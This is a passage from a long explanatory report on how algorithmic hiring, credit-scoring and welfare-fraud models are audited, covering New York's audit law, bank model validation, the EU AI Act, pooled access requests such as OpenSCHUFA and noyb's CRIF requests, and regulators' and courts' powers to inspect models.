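Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits. By early November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

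More than half of the 116 audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did publish unflattering numbers. But readers could learn little about the employer from many of these numbers. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the report, and several companies' reports on tools from one vendor contained identical results. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some of these a random number generator had produced the scores, so those audits couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

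The small number of reports does not prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, companies decide whether their own use of a tool meets these conditions. An employer that believes its recruiters give the interview as much weight as the score can conclude that it needs no audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem, since an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Records of scores and final decisions could help show which is true, but outsiders don't have them.

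The city did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

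The department has promised to train its staff, route complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert of 17 November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new division for data analysis. Many of the initiatives described in the alert concern prices and subscriptions, but it also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Employers therefore have more reason to expect enforcement than in June 2025, when Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action under the law.

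### How banks validate models

Banks have reviewed their own models for much longer, and their supervisors ask for more than output statistics. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It describes several parts of validation, including outcomes analysis and an assessment of conceptual soundness. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. The assessment of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the reasons for both.

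If a bank used Ana's formula, outcomes analysis might show that most of the people it approved repaid their loans. That would not show whether the formula should count years at an address. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers would have to ask why somebody who has just moved should be a worse risk, and whether the evidence supports it. Ana is asking nearly the same question when she asks whether the rule is justified.

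Several features of the guidance limit how much it could help her. It defines model risk by the financial harm a model could cause, so a bank can satisfy it with a model that turns away good customers, as long as the loans it makes perform well. Outcomes analysis can't easily reveal those mistakes, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that rest on no statistical or economic theory. The formula might count as a model if the bank derived the weights statistically, but it probably wouldn't if a manager made them up, so the less defensible version would probably not need validation under this guidance.

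The two kinds of testing can also overlap. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance accepts measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. A bank that relies on SHAP values for this is again inferring the design from the outputs, with the weaknesses that Bilodeau and colleagues found. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank buying a model may not receive the code, data or methodology, but still expects the bank to understand the design and monitor the results.

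The guidance isn't binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI, so a bank that used a language model to assess applications would have to choose its own controls. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The bulletin says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

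### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, providers normally assess their own high-risk systems before putting them on the market. Systems for credit scoring, hiring or public benefits don't need an outside inspector, though some biometric systems do. The provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the system meets them too, and that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The requirements it checks against have been postponed to December 2027, along with other duties.

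This review covers far more than an impact ratio. The documentation must describe the system's design choices, its training data and the provider's tests, so a reviewer who does the work properly will have white-box and outside-the-box access. But Ana will not see the documentation, because the provider keeps it for the authorities. The public gets a much shorter entry in an EU database.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them and how people will oversee it, and they must notify the authority of the results. A lender that bought its model could complete much of this assessment without seeing the model's weights. An ordinary private employer generally has no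 such duty.

### A reviewer on the payroll

In all these arrangements, the reviewer depends on the organisation under review. Employees who conclude that a profitable model should not launch may damage their careers, and an auditor who gives clients failing results may lose them. Gerchick and colleagues came across one auditor that passed tools against various standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients with bad results may have dropped the tool or not published the audit, but a reader of the published reports can't tell which.

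Rules on independence deal with part of the problem. New York's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies the data. The banking guidance calls for a more demanding standard, "effective challenge", in which reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. Outside auditors rarely have that standing. The 2011 version of the guidance advised that people with no stake in the result should generally do the validating, but the current version states that the quality of validation doesn't depend on how a bank organises its risk management.

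Good records make it harder to erase or change past audit results. Some New York employers posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the authority for a permanent public archive. A cryptographic commitment to the model and the test data would also let an investigator check later which version the auditor had tested. But good records don't ensure that the test sample was well chosen.

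Publication has been useful in New York despite weak compliance. Researchers and the comptroller's staff could find the missing data, identical results and possible violations only because some employers had published their reports. However, companies with poor results have good reason not to publish if nobody penalises them for failing to. The fine in New York can reach $1,500 per violation per day, which should encourage publication if the department starts to impose it.

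Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. An employee might have read a manager's email about keeping out recent immigrants, but fear of a lawsuit over trade secrets may keep that employee quiet. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. New York's city council is considering a package of AI bills that would go further by paying whistleblowers bounties, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026). In it, the Chamber warns of "substantial litigation risk".

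Whistleblower protections work best against deliberate wrongdoing. If a learned model has picked up a proxy that nobody at the company has noticed, no one can report it, and the company will find it only by looking for it. Internal review therefore needs people who know how to test a model as well as people who are free to speak.

### What an output report is worth

Suppose a regulator receives an internal report that gives women an impact ratio of 0.6 for one job, based on several thousand real applicants. The regulator has good grounds to open an investigation and ask the employer for a justification. If the report instead gives a ratio of 0.95 for forty jobs together, with half the applicants' details missing, the regulator can't conclude that any one of those jobs is free of discrimination. The regulator doesn't learn what caused the ratio in either case. A regulator with the power to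 demand the underlying records can at least redo the calculation for each job.

A rejected applicant can conclude much less. In the example with 150 women, the tool rejected 90. At the men's selection rate, it would have rejected 75, so 15 more women would have advanced. The report doesn't identify those 15, and even a woman who was sure she was one of them would not know why the tool rejected her.

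The same is true of a lender that approves 60% of men and 52% of women. It can publish an impact ratio of 0.87 without telling Ana that her score was 7, that she needed 10, or that the lender counted her years at an address. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to her data, and the ratio falls well short of that. The ratio could give her reason to suspect that other women have had similar refusals, but she would need their cases as well as her own to find out whether they have anything in common.

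## Review by affected people together

Ana's refusal fits the lender's formula. It also fits a rule that refuses everyone who owes more than 15,000 euros, a rule that refuses all women and a rule that refuses everybody. Her own letter gives her no way to choose among them, but other people's letters can narrow things down. Suppose she finds two other applicants:

| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Decision |
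|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 2 | Refused |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 6 | Approved |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | 2 | Approved |

Ben owes as much as Ana, so his approval rules out the limit on debt. Carla's approval rules out a ban on women. Ben's figures differ from Ana's only in the years at his address, which suggests that the lender counts them. But Ben is also a man, and the lender could be stricter with women without refusing all of them. To check, Ana would need to know what the lender decided for a woman with Ben's figures. Real applicants rarely match this closely, so a group that wants to work out a rule from its members' cases usually needs many members.

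### What individual rights ask of people

Edwards and Veale (2018) argue in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a right to an explanation leaves most of the work to the person who received the decision. Few ordinary people have used their right to request their data, and those who use it effectively are mainly journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its records. Legal aid is scarce. Someone who does get an explanation may find nothing in it to challenge, because most bias is inadvertent and may appear only in the combined results for all users.

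"Slave to the Algorithm?" (Edwards and Veale, 2017) warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that people can hardly use makes the problem seem dealt with. It compares this to privacy policies, which people accept without reading. Similarly, a lender could send every refused applicant an accurate letter while nobody looked for patterns across the letters.

Edwards and Veale think that people might understand a model better if many of them used their rights at the same time. They doubt that individuals will organise this themselves, because coordination adds to an already heavy burden. During a British election campaign, volunteers used the tool WhoTargetsMe to record the political advertisements they saw online, but the count was partial and unrepresentative.

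Edwards and Veale put more hope in organisations that act for affected people. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise such a body to complain or sue on their behalf. It also allows member states to let these bodies act without authorisation, so a consumer group could pursue a lender whose customers had noticed nothing wrong. But Edwards and Veale add that the group would struggle to establish a breach without some access to the training data, inputs, outputs and models.

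### A region and a simple rule

Refused applicants may also want to check whether the lender's explanations are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases a group would have to pool to do this. The group doesn't trust the lender, which controls both the model and the explanations and may want to look fair.

They define a local explanation as a region around one person's case together with a simple rule for everyone in that region. Ana's lender might write:

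*We refuse people who earn 2,500 to 3,500 euros a month, owe 15,000 to 25,000 euros and have lived at their address for up to four years.*

The three ranges are the region, and the rule is "refuse". The Anchors method produces explanations of this type. LIME also fits the definition, and its simple rule is a weighted sum of inputs. SHAP doesn't fit, because it gives no region in which to test its numbers.

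The **local loss** is the share of cases in the region for which the simple rule and the model disagree. If applicants are spread evenly over Ana's region, the lender's formula approves about 2.3% of them, so her explanation has a local loss of about 2.3%. The approved applicants include someone who earns 3,400 euros, owes 15,000 and has lived at the same address for four years.

The **explainability loss** is the share of all people whose local loss reaches a threshold γ that the auditor chooses. With a threshold of 5%, Ana's explanation is acceptable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to an average because an average loss of 5% could mean that every explanation is slightly wrong, or that a tenth of them are wrong half the time.

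The **locality**, λ, is the share of all cases that falls in the smallest region the lender gives anyone. A lender could give Ana a region that contains only her own application, and "refuse" would then be perfectly accurate but useless to her.

The auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the lender's explanation for each, and has to estimate the explainability loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one in three chance of being wrong if the number of cases is no more than

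c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of two errors the auditor will tolerate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small errors this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size require nearly ten times as many cases.

They also give a method that works if the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the sample in two, takes explanations from one half and tests them on decisions from the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of cases that suffices is about

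1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

where ε₁ is how far the auditor may blur the threshold and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final share. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the auditor may confuse it with anything from 5% to 15% (ε₁ = 0.5), and the share may be off by 5 points. If every region holds at least 1% of applicants, the formula gives about 40,000 cases. If the smallest holds one applicant in 10 billion, it gives 4 trillion.

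One in 10 billion is a realistic figure. If a model has 10 independent inputs, each spread evenly over its range, and an explanation covers a tenth of each range, the region it describes holds 0.1¹⁰ of all cases, or one in 10 billion. The group would need about 20 billion cases, more than twice the number of people alive, to expect two neighbours for Ana. With the three inputs her lender uses, a region of the same width holds one case in a thousand, so the group would need 2,000 cases.

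Larger regions would be easier to check, but a simple rule may fit them badly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with invented data in which every case lies on one of three nested spheres. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. If an explanation for a case on the outer sphere uses a ball-shaped region and a weighted sum, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region holds at most 3^(1 − d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 inputs and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

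The later theoretical paper *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the result for explanations like Ana's. It relates the difficulty to how many people one can pick without any falling in another's region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations", even when a campaign organisation coordinates them. They would leave auditing to a third party with more access to the model.

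### Why "never" is too strong

They make an exception in their own paper, where they accept that people can audit Anchors explanations for tabular data with few inputs. Many lending rules use data of this kind. A model with many inputs can also have simple explanations. If an explanation restricts only two of 10 inputs, each to a tenth of its range, the region it covers holds 1% of applicants. Real inputs are also correlated, so applicants cluster in some regions and leave others empty.

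Finding two neighbours for Ana takes 20 billion cases, but a group can learn something from fewer if it asks the easier question of how often explanations fail across the group. In a pool of a million people, pairing each person's region with every other person's case gives about a trillion pairs. If each region holds one case in 10 billion, about 100 of these pairs will be matches. If the explanations were no better than coin tosses for people nearby, about 50 of the 100 would be wrong.

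That would expose a lender that had largely invented its explanations, but it wouldn't identify everyone who received a false one. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns how many people's explanations exceed the threshold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a few neighbours in each region give no information about that number. With 20 inputs instead of 10, a group would need 10 billion people to expect a single match, so even the easier test soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows.

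The assumption of random cases matters more. An auditor who can make up applications doesn't have to wait for Ana's neighbours to apply. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an auditor who draws n cases from inside the region and submits them. The chance that the measured accuracy of the explanation is off by Δ or more is at most

2 × e^(−2Δ²n)

738 queries are enough for an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many inputs the model has. But if the model had 10 inputs, finding 738 people in Ana's region among random applicants would take over 7 trillion cases.

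But Ana can't submit 738 invented applications. The lender will want proof of her identity and income, and false statements on a loan application can be a crime. The applications might also hurt her credit score. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), people object that companies' inquiries about them can count against them even if they pay every bill.

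Huang and Grote propose letting affected people submit a few of their own counterfactuals, which would change this. If every refused applicant could send in one altered application, 738 of them together could check Ana's explanation. The law would have to give them that ability, because they don't gain it by pooling their letters.

### When the explanations are honest

Yadav and colleagues mostly study an easier case, in which the company tells the truth and the auditor chooses the queries. The auditor wants to know whether changing one input, such as sex or postcode, ever changes a decision by itself. Without explanations, the auditor would run paired tests on random applications until one pair got different decisions.

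If the model is a weighted sum with a threshold, a single honest counterfactual can replace all this. The counterfactual has to be the nearest case with the opposite decision, measuring distance in a straight line. For Ana, that case has these differences from her own:

| | Change in the model's units | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.643 | 643 euros more a month |
| Debt | −0.429 | 4,286 euros less |
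| Years at address | +0.214 | About two and a half months more |

The changes are in the ratio 3 : −2 : 1, the same as the lender's weights, because the shortest way to the boundary always runs in the direction of the weights. Ana could work out from one letter, without a group, that the lender counts years at an address and that a year is worth a third as much as 1,000 euros a month.

But this works only with that measure of distance. With the one that Wachter and colleagues recommend, Ana's letter might mention only her income, which would make it easier to read but worse for auditing.

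Honest explanations also help with decision trees. The company reveals the path of questions that led to a decision, and the auditor chooses the next query to reach a different branch. Yadav and colleagues tested this on three data sets and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. For the largest tree trained on credit default data, which had 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries to discover that the tree used sex in its decisions, compared with 905 for random testing. Across all the trees, the average ranged from 2 to 54 queries with explanations and from 9 to 905 without.

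Anchors are less dependable. In the worst case they provide no information beyond the decisions themselves, although typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed for a model trained on American income data.

If a company reports its real decisions but explains them falsely, an auditor can detect this by sampling inside the regions the explanations describe. Yadav and colleagues advise against this check. An auditor who distrusts the company should ignore its explanations and test its decisions, which takes fewer queries. About 300 random pairs are enough to find an input that changes the decision in 1% of pairs, whereas checking one anchor to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,000 queries.

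### Three thousand donated credit records

In 2018, two German organisations, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, tried to work out SCHUFA's formula from people's own records. Their project, OpenSCHUFA, helped people request their data and asked them to upload the table of scores. Donors could add details such as age, income, postcode and number of recent moves, according to AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*.

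The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported over 30,000 requests to SCHUFA but only about 3,000 donated records. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* describes how data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of them. They found that some people had poor scores despite having no negative entries, such as unpaid debts. They also found that SCHUFA used several versions of its scores at once, and that in one case two versions differed by up to 10 per cent. A customer's result could therefore depend on which version the bank bought.

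The strongest finding is that different versions of the score exist, since a single record with two scores for the same person proves it. The Open Knowledge Foundation also concluded that the procedure was "broken" because people without debts or defaults got bad scores, but that doesn't follow. A score predicts future payments, and someone with a clean record may still be a higher risk than average. To show that the scores were wrong, the project would have needed to know who later failed to pay.

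The project also did not recover the formula. Age, sex and frequent moves seemed to matter, but the organisers couldn't say how, or whether SCHUFA counted them separately or in combination. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the banking trade publication *bank und markt*, attributes this to the size of the sample, which by SCHUFA's count covered 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people on file.

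The percentage is a poor argument, because a random sample of 2,800 people would measure any share of the population to within 2 percentage points, whether SCHUFA held records on 67 million people or 67 thousand. The real weakness was that the donors had chosen themselves. The organisers admitted that the donors came mainly from certain social circles, and according to the article, people with disappointing scores were probably especially keen to take part.

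The project had planned to correct this by appealing to groups that were missing from the data. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, however, SCHUFA began to give people much less data than before, so the new records were no use to the project. The GDPR was meant to strengthen the right of access, but at least for a time it made collective review harder.

### A formula people can add up

Eight years later SCHUFA replaced its scores. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that the change took place on 16 March and cut the number of criteria from 250 to twelve. SCHUFA gives people points for each criterion, which they can add up to a total between 100 and 999. Companies see the same total as the customer. SCHUFA attributes the change to new consumer habits and a wish for transparency. Public pressure and the CJEU's judgment may have contributed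 too, but SCHUFA does not credit the donated records.

This is close to what OpenSCHUFA wanted, but people still complained. vzbv collected cases that consumer advice centres had recorded between March and May 2026. One man with over 300,000 euros available and no debts objected to a score of 695. Others had dropped a grade overnight even though nothing in their finances had changed, and received only general replies when they asked why.

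Some of the complaints could have come from Ana. One person wanted to correct the recorded age of their address, but SCHUFA would do so only if they supplied an official certificate at their own expense. Another asked what their home had to do with their finances, and they couldn't learn that from the number of points an address is worth.

Advice centres record cases because they are striking, so vzbv warns that its collection can't show how common any problem is. A supervisory authority can still use the collection to decide what to investigate. If several people report that SCHUFA won't say where a false entry came from, the authority can ask SCHUFA about those entries without first establishing how many there are.

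### What 2,440 Austrians found out

The Austrian data protection organisation noyb ran a more organised version of the same idea. It made access requests on behalf of 2,440 people to CRIF, a credit agency that scores Austrians from 250 to 700. CRIF says that it answered them on 26 August 2025. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) gives the first results, based on more than 28,000 scores that CRIF had passed to companies:

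| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Women | 547 |
| Men | 522 |
| Vienna | 523 |
| Graz | 519 |
| Linz | 513 |
| Rest of Austria | 530 |

The score also rose by about 2.6 points for each year of age. A 40-year difference would therefore come to about 104 points, far more than any gap in the table.

noyb drew two conflicting conclusions from these figures. It wrote in its release that age appeared to have the greatest influence. In the same release, its chairman, Max Schrems, said that the score depends primarily on address data and that age and gender have only a minor influence. City averages can't show which conclusion is right, because scores varied considerably within each city, and a street or building could matter much more than the city does. Older people may also live at different kinds of address from younger people. If noyb had been able to choose its queries, it could have submitted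 one invented person at different addresses in Vienna and compared the scores.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of scores, because each participant had about 11 scores and scores for the same person are not independent evidence. The participants had volunteered, as in Germany.

noyb had one thing that OpenSCHUFA lacked, which was information about participants' finances. It planned to compare this with their scores to see whether the scores meant anything, and noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) called the comparison almost complete in January. When noyb announced court action in June, it still gave no results from the comparison. CRIF defends its method as scientific and an excellent way for companies to limit the risk of default.

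The requests revealed far more about where CRIF got its data. CRIF's answers named three address brokers as the main sources. noyb then sent the brokers requests for the same 2,440 people and learned that the brokers had taken data from public registers, such as the land register and the register of associations. The largest supplier, AZ Direct, had sold CRIF over 7 million records but could name a specific source for almost none of the participants. Collecting more scores would not have revealed any of this. The right of access gave ordinary people outside-the-box access to the origins of the data, but not to the formula.

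That evidence also proved more useful in law. In June 2026 noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF and invited people to join a claim for damages, hoping to win about 500 euros for each of them. It is using the EU's Representative Actions Directive, so Edwards and Veale's complaint about the lack of class actions in Europe is now partly out of date. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), Austria's highest civil court has since ruled in separate cases that credit agencies may not collect data from brokers that process it for marketing. The claimants didn't have to show how CRIF calculated its scores, or that any score was wrong.

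### Drivers who pooled their trips

Uber drivers have used access requests to study their pay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* analysed data shared by 258 British drivers, covering about 1.5 million trips. It found that after Uber introduced a new variable pricing system, hourly pay fell and the company kept a larger share of fares.

No single driver could have shown this, since a bad month may be due to bad luck or a change in working hours. The pooled records showed outcomes without access to Uber's formula, but they couldn't show why Uber offered a particular driver a particular fare. The drivers also depended on Uber to hand over complete data in a usable form, and complaints from French drivers about how it handled data requests later led to a fine.

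### Welfare fraud models in three countries

Journalists and campaigners have investigated models used in Sweden, France and Rotterdam to select welfare claimants for fraud checks. They had different access in each place, so their findings give some idea of what investigators can learn from a model or its code that they can't learn from its outputs alone.

Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose how its model worked. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained records on about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents of sick children. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency had picked some of the 6,000 at random, which gave the reporters a comparison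 group. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, better than a volunteer sample could provide. But the reporters couldn't say which inputs had caused it, or whether the model used a person's background directly or through a proxy.

In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions of the model that the family benefits agency used to choose households for checks. The code contained the criteria and their weights, so nobody had to infer them. Having a low income, being unemployed and combining work with a disability benefit all raised a household's risk score. The code alone couldn't show how many innocent families the agency had investigated. The agency withheld the version then in use, so the campaigners couldn't confirm that it worked the same way.

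Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports and its partners the most access, handing over the model it had used until 2021 to rank people on benefits and the data behind it. As *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article in WIRED, explains, they could run as many paired tests on invented claimants as they liked, which affected people can't do. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised a claimant's score.

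They could also see how the city had prepared the 315 inputs. Some recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, not its content, so a compliment had the same effect as a criticism. Someone with only the scores might have noticed that claimants with comments in their files scored differently, but would probably have assumed that the content of the comments affected the score.

The people these models selected could hardly have started the investigations themselves, since many didn't know a model had scored them. Reporters and campaigners used public records laws to get the French code and the Rotterdam model. Those laws generally wouldn't oblige Ana's lender, a private company, to give her anything.

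## Review by authorities and courts

Ana's lender must by law give its formula to a data protection authority that needs it for an investigation, though it can refuse a journalist. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work. It can also obtain all the personal data it needs and, within national procedural rules, enter the company's premises and inspect its equipment. It could ask Ana's lender for the formula, every decision from the past year and the minutes of the meeting that adopted the formula. If it finds a breach, it can fine the lender and order it to change or stop the processing.

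An authority that used all these powers would have little need for black-box evaluation. But it may lack the staff to understand a large model, and companies can contest its demands in court. A review may therefore start with the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes it examines nothing else.

### Documents first, source code last

The AI Act gives further powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU rules. A lender's market surveillance authority is normally its existing financial supervisor. Under Article 74, providers of high-risk systems must give these authorities full access to documentation and to training and testing data, through a remote connection where appropriate.

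An authority can get access to source code only as a last resort. It has to give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention a model's weights, which matter more than the code if the model is a neural network. An authority that wanted the weights would probably have to rely on its general power to demand technical information about a product.

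That general power comes from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also allows unannounced inspections and lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity. The AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. By posing as an ordinary customer, an authority can compare what the public gets with what the company tells the authority.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. If the documentation doesn't show whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The requirements for credit scoring and hiring systems apply only from December 2027, so authorities have had little occasion to use these powers on those systems.

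Ana's lender may fall outside the AI Act. As amended in July 2026, the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A formula that a manager made up and a programmer typed in probably doesn't do that. The GDPR applies however the lender arrived at its rule, so the data protection authority would keep its powers.

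### How courts use output evidence

A court can order a company to disclose its rule, or appoint an expert to work out what the company should disclose, as the Vienna court did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It can also put pressure on a company by deciding who has to prove what.

In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union showed that an employer paid women less on average than men in the same grade. The employees couldn't tell how the employer had calculated their individual supplements. The EU's highest court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows, across a relatively large number of employees, that women are paid less on average than men, the employer has to prove that the system isn't discriminatory. The union needed only the system's outputs to shift the burden of proof, but the employer could hardly meet that burden without explaining the system.

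The court was less generous to an individual in *Meister* (2012), holding that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it added that a national court may count an employer's refusal to provide any information among the facts that suggest discrimination. Both rulings concern discrimination on grounds that EU law protects, such as sex and ethnic origin. They wouldn't help Ana if her only complaint was that the lender treats people who have recently moved as bad risks.

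### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can audit an AI system rigorously through queries alone. They write mainly about large general-purpose models, but most of their reasons also apply to lending.

Casper and colleagues first object that queries show how a model handles particular cases, which is a poor basis for predicting how it will handle others. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a lender's program discards some applications before the formula scores them, an outsider sees only refusals and can't tell which part produced them. Test results can mislead, for example when a model was trained on the test cases and does better on them than on new ones. Casper and colleagues also consider explanations built from queries unreliable, and the experiments with SHAP support this view. Finally, an auditor who finds a fault through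 queries learns little that would help the developers repair it.

White-box access makes it easier to search for faults. Suppose a neural network scores applicants on 1,000 inputs, and an auditor wants to know how a small change in each input would affect the score of one applicant, Ana. With queries alone, the auditor needs 1,001 of them, one for her original application and one for each changed input. With the weights, the auditor can calculate all 1,000 effects at once by working backwards through the network from the score to the inputs, which takes a few times as much computation as a single query. The auditor can then change her application slightly in the direction that affects the score most, and repeat the calculation until the decision flips.

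An auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether it easily returns to behaviour that its developers had suppressed. This test matters more for chatbots than for lending models. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide what to test. For instance, an auditor who found a lender's memo about keeping out recent immigrants could check how the model uses an applicant's years at an address.

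How much a reviewer gains from access to a model's weights depends on the question and the model. The weights don't help estimate last year's approval gap, and they helped little in Liu and Yang's test. Casper and colleagues make a better case for using them to find rare failures, which random sampling easily misses.

### Secrecy, cost and skill

Casper and colleagues argue that companies can give auditors white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let auditors run their tools through a remote interface, or it can admit them to a secure room. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks. Companies' objection that auditors could leak their models is even weaker when the auditor is a supervisory authority, whose staff are already bound to secrecy.

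Cost and skill are harder to dismiss. Someone has to run the model and understand the results, and a large model needs expensive hardware. Neither is a problem with a three-input formula. Language models can now do some of the testing, but Liu and Yang's results suggest that an authority would still need people who could tell which reported problems are real.

Access has grown since 2024, at least formally. The AI Act is now law, and some platforms offer interfaces for researchers or have to share data with them. But Godinot and colleagues report that companies have repeatedly delayed access they had promised or owed, and sometimes never provided it, and that some of the data companies did share contained errors that undermined published research. They also report that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation on the platform.

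### When the company supplies the answers

In a simple audit, the authority sends a lender test applications, and the lender returns a decision on each. These decisions may differ from those the public gets, either because the lender has updated its model or because it knows it is being audited and wants to pass. The authority can't detect this from the decisions alone.

A few answers can matter a great deal. Suppose the authority allows an approval gap of 5 points and tests 200 men and 200 women:

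| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions the public would get | 120 of 200 (60%) | 108 of 200 (54%) | 6 points |
| Answers the authority receives | 120 of 200 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 5 points |

Two answers separate a fail from a pass. In general, Godinot and colleagues show that the number is at least

(gap − limit) × size of the smaller group

rounded up, which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2. Uneven groups make the result more fragile. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, a single answer would move their approval rate by 2.5 points, and one would be enough.

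With a sample of 400, the usual formula gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points on the gap between men and women, so the authority shouldn't base a verdict on a 1-point difference even if every answer is true. A larger sample reduces the margin of error but helps less with false answers. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, changing the gap by 1 point would take 50 false answers, which is still only 0.5% of the total.

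The authority can protect itself by including check cases, for which it already knows what the lender decided. Refusal letters are an obvious source, so people who complain to an authority also give it a means of testing the lender's answers. It could get others by applying under a cover identity. If m of the n answers differ from the real decisions, and the lender can't recognise the k check cases, the chance that at least one of them exposes a difference is about

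1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If two of the lender's 400 answers differ from what an independent check would show, and the authority checks 20, its chance of noticing a discrepancy is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To have a 95% chance, it would have to verify about 310 of the 400 answers independently, and it would then have little need for the lender's answers.

A mismatch gives the authority a specific reason to ask for the lender's formula and its earlier versions. It doesn't prove dishonesty, because the lender may have changed the formula since it sent the letter.

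### The model used afterwards

An accurate audit can also go out of date. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the approval gap could grow if a company replaced the audited model with one that gives the same answers for every audited case. They assume the new model can treat everyone else in any way.

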